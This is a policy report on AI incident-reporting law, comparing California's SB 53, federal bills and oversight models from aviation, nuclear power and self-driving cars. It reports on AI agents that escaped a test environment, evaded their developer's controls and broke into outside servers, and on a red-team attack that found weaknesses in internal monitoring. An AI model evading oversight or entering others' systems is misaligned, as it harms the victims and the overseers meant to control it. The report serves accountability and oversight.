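Companies may also hesitate to use the channel because a candid report can help someone sue them. Hoefer notes that the details most useful for preventing another incident, such as what failed and when engineers knew about it, are also useful to plaintiffs and prosecutors. NIST, CISA and the NSA could reduce this fear by promising confidentiality, but the public would then learn less.

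SB 53 can give federal guidance legal force. Cal OES can designate a federal law, rule or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer can then choose to follow the federal standard instead, and breaking it becomes a violation of California law. New York's law has a similar provision but also requires developers to send the state a copy of each report. The October guidance might be a candidate because its definition is broad, but Cal OES would have to decide whether voluntary sharing without a firm deadline is equivalent to a 15-day duty.

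### Other countries' rules

Many of the people and organisations that agents can reach are in countries with no frontier developer. Schwab and colleagues studied 20 such jurisdictions, counting the EU as one, and found that only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law. Reporting duties there mostly come from older industry-specific rules and apply to the businesses that use AI systems rather than the companies that build the models. A bank might have to report that an AI tool had failed even though the tool's developer had no duty to explain why.

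*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from the Chinese-led World Internet Conference, reached a similar conclusion from public information on 24 countries. It found that under 30% of them, or at most seven, have relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Australia's government learned of the Medicare breach because OpenAI chose to tell it, and in many other countries a developer would have no obvious office to contact.

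### Records of reports and penalties

No public record shows how many incidents developers have reported under SB 53 or whether California has fined anyone for failing to report. The lack of a figure is expected, since the first summary is not due until 2027. But without these records, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the state, and they cannot yet judge whether companies read the definition narrowly.

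On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta used other laws to sue OpenAI over the breach, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped their test environment. The complaint also accuses the company of misleading the public, according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

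Press accounts of the suit do not mention a claim that OpenAI failed to file a report under SB 53. Bonta may have concluded that the breach was not a critical safety incident, or OpenAI may have reported it confidentially. Bonta may also have found the Unfair Competition Law easier to use, since it prohibits unlawful business practices in general and courts have interpreted it for decades.

The older law carries a much smaller penalty per violation. Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation, along with an order for better monitoring and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). He described the breach as "only one of 80 known incidents". If a court counted each of the 80 as one violation, the total would be $200,000, compared with a maximum of $80 million for 80 violations of SB 53. Counting violations another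 way, such as by the number of people misled, might produce a far larger sum.

OpenAI has individually described far fewer than 80 incidents. Bonta did not say in the statement whether all 80 involved OpenAI or who knew about them. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that OpenAI has said that reviewing its agents' logs will take months and that it has been notifying dozens of third parties, so more incidents may emerge.

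The lawsuit could make more of this public than SB 53 does. Bonta can demand internal documents from OpenAI and question its staff under oath, and evidence that either side uses in court is normally public unless a judge seals it. If the case reaches that stage without a settlement, the evidence may show who at OpenAI received the warning in late May and what they did about it.

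## Proposed rules and the evidence for them

Congress is considering several bills that would make AI developers report incidents to the federal government. The bills' sponsors have to decide whether reports are mandatory, who receives them, who checks them and who can read them. Aviation, nuclear power and self-driving cars provide evidence on each choice.

### Mandatory and voluntary reports

On 1 December 1974, an airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no system for warning other airlines.

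The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates US aviation, started a voluntary reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power over pilots, began handling the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares reporting in nine industries and treats NASA's system as the gold standard for voluntary systems.

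Near misses like United's are much more common than accidents. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm, and a separate estimate of up to 300 near misses for every harmful event. At that ratio, a rule that covered only harmful events would capture one event in 301.

The Federal Railroad Administration set up a version of ASRS for trains, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part. Some later withdrew because they thought the system was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would work for AI either. AI developers compete intensely and guard their technical details. Unions help the FAA run some of its other reporting programmes, but AI developers' staff have almost no unions.

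Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can report to NASA without their employers' permission. A similar channel for AI would let an engineer report an incident even if the chief executive wanted to keep it secret. But the engineer's identity would be harder to hide, because only a few people may have worked on the model involved. The voluntary channel that NIST, CISA and the NSA announced in October 2026 is for developers, so it depends on the company's willingness to report.

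Legal duties are more useful for serious events that companies would rather hide. Wei and Heim cite Kesari (2023), who found that complaints of identity theft fell by about 10% on average when states made companies report data breaches to the attorney general. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13% in states that closed this loophole. California's phrase "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" could become a similar loophole if companies read it narrowly.

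Healthcare has relied heavily on voluntary reports. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, found that, as a result, incidents were missing from the data and researchers could not compare the data they had. They recommend combining mandatory reports, voluntary reports for incidents outside the mandate, and a channel for the public to report incidents.

That combination would suit AI. A law could require developers to report a few kinds of event that they can recognise in their own logs, such as an agent entering an outside system or disabling a monitor, whether or not anyone was hurt. Requiring them to report every near miss could overwhelm the regulator, since a filter might block the same behaviour thousands of times a day. It would be better for developers to report those cases through a voluntary channel or as a periodic total.

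### Protection for candid reports

Pilots report to NASA partly because the law limits what the FAA can do with their reports. NASA removes names before sharing the reports, and the FAA cannot use them to punish anyone, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. A pilot who files within ten days can usually also avoid a penalty if the FAA learns of an unintentional violation some other way, though the FAA can still record the violation.

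The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents but cannot punish anyone, publishes its reports in full. Federal law keeps the board's conclusions about the probable cause out of lawsuits for damages, but victims' families can still learn what happened and use the investigators' factual findings when they sue.

An AI law could separate facts from explanations in a similar way. The developer would have to publish when the incident happened, when its staff discovered it and what kind of organisation it affected. It would send its engineers' early analysis of the cause to an authority that could not use it as evidence against the company. Plaintiffs and prosecutors could still demand the underlying logs. Anthropic changed its explanation of its July 2026 incidents within six weeks. Without this protection, a company might not offer an early explanation if it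 expected to see it quoted in court.

Crash reporting for self-driving cars provides some evidence that companies will still report incidents if the public can read what they report. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. It publishes much of the data with the companies' names. But companies can ask NHTSA to withhold their descriptions of crashes as confidential business information. Tesla did so routinely for years, so the public often could not tell how its reported crashes had happened.

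Confidentiality is harder to justify when a victim needs the information to prevent further harm. Hugging Face needed to know which company's agents had entered its servers, and it would not have learned this from a confidential report to a regulator. Every US state already requires companies to notify people whose personal data was exposed in a breach. A similar rule for AI incidents would require companies to notify victims even if the regulator kept the full report secret.

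### What Cruise left out

A mandatory report can be incomplete. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, which was majority-owned by General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise knew about the dragging by the next morning. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees knew of it before the company met officials on 3 October. At those meetings, Cruise staff tried to play a video of the whole crash but did not mention the dragging, expecting the officials to notice it. Internet problems may have kept some officials from seeing it. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports to NHTSA and showed journalists footage that ended before it.

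California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another government agency. The department obtained the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise said it had shown the department the full video at their first meeting. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards regulators, and said the evidence did not establish that Cruise had intended to mislead them.

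Cruise later paid three penalties:

- $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission;
- $1.5 million to NHTSA for incomplete crash reports;
- a $500,000 criminal fine, after it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation.

Cruise's fines came to about $2.1 million, less than 0.1% of the roughly $2.7 billion that GM lost on Cruise in 2023. Losing the permits did much more damage. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. AI developers do not need a comparable permit to train or use a model in the United States, so a fine for an incomplete report would have to be much larger to have a similar effect.

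The Cruise case is clear evidence of incomplete reporting, since staff had detected the dragging and a rule required a report. It is weaker evidence about concentrated ownership, because the published findings attribute the failure to Cruise's own leaders and not to GM. The case also shows why a regulator needs a second source, since the omission came out only because two agencies were in contact and there was a video the department could demand.

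### Auditors and embedded evaluators

An auditor can compare a company's report with its records, but may be lenient with a company that pays for the audit. The best evidence comes from Gujarat, India, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) found that these auditors reported 7% of plants as exceeding a limit on airborne particles, when the true figure was 59%.

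The researchers then tested a different system on randomly chosen plants. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had someone else repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under this system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants reduced their pollution.

A draft bill that Anthropic gave to lawmakers would let developers pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The evidence from Gujarat suggests that this condition is not enough. An auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to please the client even if the fee is fixed. Having the government assign evaluators and pay them from a levy on developers would remove much of that incentive.

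An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a developer with continuing access to its systems. A similar practice is well established in nuclear power, where the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations its own inspectors at every operating plant. They can watch daily work and read records before an accident happens. Anthropic promised in September 2026 to admit embedded evaluators, and OpenAI said it would do the same. But an AI company can change a voluntary arrangement, whereas a nuclear plant cannot remove the inspectors, who work for the NRC.

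That month, a group of organisations including Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund asked the Senate to make independent audits mandatory. In a letter published by one of the signatories, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they wrote that the labs' voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

Evaluators also need reliable methods. OpenAI proposed federal rules in 2026, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the most important ones, including third-party audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist. This is a serious problem for an auditor who must judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe, but checking whether a company has reported its known incidents is easier. For example, METR's investigators tested the completeness of OpenAI's transcripts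 by tracing 100 random messages.

### An industry body or a government office

Companies can also report to a body they run themselves. The American nuclear industry created one after failing to learn from a near miss. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and the operators initially misread the problem but recovered. Eighteen months later, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there, who had not been warned about the earlier event, made a similar mistake, and part of the reactor's core melted.

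Nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later in 1979. It collects accounts of events at each plant and sends the lessons to the others. Its teams, which include staff from other nuclear companies, regularly inspect and rate plants. The ratings are not public, but company heads learn how their plants compare. The industry's insurer also considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

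INPO had some success. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. But the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so the improvement was not all due to INPO.

*Hostages of Each Other* (Joseph Rees, 1994) recounts that INPO, an industry body, criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed its criticism with the owner's board, and the company's two top executives left in 1988. INPO's influence therefore depended partly on a regulator that could close a plant.

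INPO's secrecy also limited what the public could learn. A campaign group asked the NRC to release reports that INPO had voluntarily given the agency, but a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the NRC could withhold them. The NRC had argued that publishing the reports would make INPO less willing to share information. Even a government office that receives an industry body's reports may therefore be unable to pass them on without losing access to future reports.

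The nearest equivalent in AI is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded in 2023. In March 2025 it announced that all its members, then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed an agreement to share information. xAI was not a member. The agreement covers exploitable flaws, attempts to misuse or gain unauthorised access to AI systems, and worrying new capabilities. Safety incidents are not a separate category, though an agent that got into someone else's server by accident might reveal a flaw or a capability.

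The forum does not inspect or rate its members as INPO does, and no regulator like the NRC can shut them down. Nuclear companies also had less to lose by sharing information, because most of them sold electricity in separate regions. The two industries are more alike in how one company's failure affects the others, which gives AI developers a reason both to help each other prevent incidents and to keep incidents from the public. The forum can therefore supplement a government reporting system but would be a poor replacement for one.

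### The bills in Congress

The main House proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026. It grew out of a June draft that closely followed the frontier-AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Republican Nathaniel Moran had introduced a narrower bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, on 25 June. Anthropic's draft, which became public in October, has no known sponsor.

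In the table, a dash means that the accounts cited in this section do not give the term.

| | AI Incident Reporting Act | FRONTIER Act (July version) | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Listed behaviours, capabilities and security breaches | Four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which need no harm | "Critical" safety incidents |
| Deadline for developers | 7 days from discovery | 72 hours | – |
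| Recipient | Secretary of Commerce | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Department of Commerce |
| Outside checks | – | Annual audits for large developers; continuing assessment of the very largest by licensed verifiers | Periodic reviews by registered evaluators, whom developers may pay |
| Power to halt a model | – | Commerce can issue an emergency order | Commerce must ask a federal judge |
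| Effect on state law | – | Overrides some state rules, with exceptions | Overrides some state rules, including on incident reports |

The Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* lists the events that Moran's bill covers, including a model trying to evade human oversight or resist shutdown, the theft of model weights, and evidence that a model can speed up the development of more powerful AI. The Commerce Department would have to tell congressional leaders about the most serious incidents within 48 hours. Developers could send a short first report and add details later, which would remove one reason for delay.

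Moran's bill would probably have covered the Hugging Face breach, because the agents evaded OpenAI's controls. OpenAI traced the breach to its agents on 20 July, so a report would have been due by 27 July, eight days earlier than under California's 15-day limit. If the problematic behaviour that OpenAI staff noticed in late May also qualified, the government would have heard about it by early June, more than a month before the break-in.

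It is less clear that the bill would have covered the Australian Medicare breach. An agent can enter someone else's computer without trying to evade its developer's oversight, and the release does not list unauthorised access to outside systems as a trigger. Anthropic's visa forms are an even worse fit for the list. A framework by Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, would cover more agent incidents because it includes loss of control over autonomous agents and failures of critical safeguards, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

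The FRONTIER Act has a broader trigger than California's law, although both define catastrophic risk using the same thresholds for casualties and damage (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that three of the bill's four kinds of incident require no harm and that the sponsors cut the deadline from 15 days in the June draft to 72 hours.

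Representative Erin Houchin, who supports the July bill, said that an event like the Hugging Face breach "shouldn't stay behind closed doors", according to a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. But the bill's reports go to the new Under Secretary (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026), and telling an official about an incident does not make it public.

Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Trahan was revising the bill by late November. Under the new version, developers would have to report more about incidents. They would also face audits and have to disclose information about recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to develop further AI with people playing only a small part. The revised bill would override only state laws that are less strict. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

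A federal rule can replace a stronger state rule. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that Anthropic's draft mirrors language in California's SB 53 and would override state rules on reporting critical incidents. If the draft also copies California's definition of a critical incident, federal law would have the same gaps, and states could not fill them. Under Trahan's revision, a state could still require developers to report more kinds of incidents.

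The 72-hour deadline in Anthropic's draft applies to outside evaluators who find an imminent risk, not to a developer's own incident reports. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the duty to report major incidents without mentioning a fine for breaking it. The power to halt a model would do little to enforce that duty, because it would apply only to an imminent risk as large as a catastrophic risk under SB 53. A developer could hide an incident like the Medicare breach without coming near that threshold.

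Other proposals are less developed. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of a SAFE AI Act in November. Senator Mark Warner had already used that name for a different plan, in which NIST would lead a process to test and verify models. Crowell & Moring describe two bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, that would rely on lawsuits instead of reports by making developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents. Such suits could bring out evidence in court, but only if the victim knew whom to sue.

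Senators also discussed letting the commerce secretary send in government auditors and demand proof that developers were taking reasonable care, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that those talks had stalled by 29 September.

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but lawmakers still disagree about whether federal law should override state laws, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). President Trump has suggested he would not sign new rules for AI. With 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House, Democrats would need about 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives to override a veto if everyone voted.

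### Models that only the company uses

Several of the most serious incidents of 2026 involved models that the public could not use. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose that developers regularly describe how they use models in their own research and operations. Their list has four parts:

- **Capabilities:** how the internal models compare with public ones, including on standard tests.
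- **Use:** what tasks the models do, how long they work without human direction, and how much of their work a person reviews.
- **Safeguards:** how the company monitors the models and whether it has tried to defeat its own monitoring.
- **Governance:** who can use the models, which uses are forbidden, and how staff report incidents.

This would help outsiders judge whether a silent company has looked for incidents, which they do not know in Dye's model of disclosure. It would not reveal any particular incident.

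Charnock and colleagues accept that such details could help competitors or show an attacker how to avoid a safeguard. They suggest publishing summaries and giving the details to regulators or trusted outsiders. They also describe how a researcher from METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. A reporting duty doesn't help with incidents that monitoring misses because of such weaknesses.

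The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a House bill, would let government evaluators ask developers for estimates of how much AI development work nobody had reviewed, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI*. They could ask only developers that had joined the government's testing programme, and joining would remain voluntary.

### Rules aimed at control itself

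Most of these proposals regulate what a company must report, regardless of who controls it. The clearest exception is the FRONTIER Act's public register of large developers, which would require them to reveal their beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control them). *Congress moves at tech pace* predicts that at least the Commerce Department would see the owners' names. The register's usefulness, like that of New York's, would depend on whether it recorded voting rights as well as equity. It would help officials identify who could order a company to make an incident public, but would not give anyone else that power.

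A rule could go further by requiring managers to inform independent directors. Since 2002, the audit committees of most companies listed in the United States have had to provide a way for staff to complain anonymously about accounting. Congress could extend this requirement to safety incidents, and also require managers to send the committee each incident report they send to the government, at the same time. These rules would apply even at a controlled company such as SpaceX.

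Musk or Zuckerberg could still replace directors who pressed for disclosure, but managers could no longer lawfully keep directors uninformed. At OpenAI, the reports could go to the foundation's safety committee, and at Anthropic to the trust. Under such a rule, OpenAI's independent directors would have had a right to learn about the 2022 test in India. Neither Baker Botts' summary of Anthropic's draft nor Crowell & Moring's survey of the bills mentions a duty to inform directors.

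Keeping evidence outside the company would limit its control more directly. After an air accident, the NTSB takes charge of the flight recorders, so the airline cannot choose which parts investigators hear. An AI company may delete its logs before anyone knows they matter. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) warn that the EU's six-month legal minimum for keeping logs may be too short for some attacks on agents. Anthropic found its oldest visa forms after about 13 months, so a company that deleted its logs after six months might never have found them.

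A developer could keep its logs private and still let an outside body check them for tampering, by depositing cryptographic hashes of the logs with that body every day. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file. It reveals almost nothing about the file's contents, but even a small change to the file produces a different hash. An investigator could later use the hashes to tell whether anyone had altered or removed the logs. The hashes could not prove that the developer had recorded everything, so someone would still have to inspect how it kept its logs.

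### Rules that large developers help to write

The companies these bills would regulate are also trying to shape them. Anthropic wrote its own draft, and OpenAI published a blueprint. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the commentator's newsletter Amuse on X, cites Washington Examiner reports that OpenAI's lobbyists also supported provisions of the FRONTIER Act. Moran's bill would have Commerce consult developers, among others, when it sets the reporting thresholds (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026).

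A close relationship between a regulator and the companies it supervises creates a risk of regulatory capture, in which the agency comes to serve those companies. Wei and Heim raise this concern about copying the FAA's relationship with airlines. The FAA also let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying Boeing's aircraft. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about flight-control software involved in two 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people. The FAA depended on Boeing for information, and an AI regulator would likewise depend on AI companies.

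Developers know things that lawmakers need to know. The FAA involved airlines and pilots early when it designed ASRS, and Wei and Heim cite this as one reason it succeeded. A company's support for a rule also does not make the rule weak. CNA reported that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" and said it went further than other frontier labs had, though he considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

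A better test is whether the company's proposal lets it keep decisions that an independent rule-maker would take away. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their evaluators and would replace some state reporting rules that Anthropic already has to follow. It would also introduce outside reviews and whistleblower protections that bind Anthropic's competitors. Lawmakers could keep the reviews and protections but have the government choose the evaluators and let states set stricter rules.

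A separate objection is that compliance costs protect large companies from new competitors. If audits and paperwork cost $10 million a year, that would be 2% of revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million a year, but only 0.02% for one that takes in $50 billion. The cost could drive out smaller developers and leave even fewer companies holding the evidence about incidents.

The FRONTIER Act would impose different duties on companies of different sizes. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, said it focuses on a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would need a licensed verifier for continuing assessments.

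Amuse on X accepts that these tiers protect very small companies but worries about a shortage of verifiers. If the government licensed only three and each had a long waiting list, a growing developer could be delayed even if it was safe. The bill tries to address this by having the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, check every year whether there are enough verifiers and whether they are independent. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and campaigns for this model, argues that verifiers will compete to improve their methods and that the government can revoke the licences of those that do poor work. But verifiers may also compete by being lenient, as the auditors in Gujarat had reason to do.

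The cost objection is much stronger against licensed audits than against incident reports, because a developer that has already investigated a break-in can send the government a short account at little extra cost. Small developers' agents can also enter other people's computers, so there is a good case for applying the reporting duty to more companies than the audit duty.
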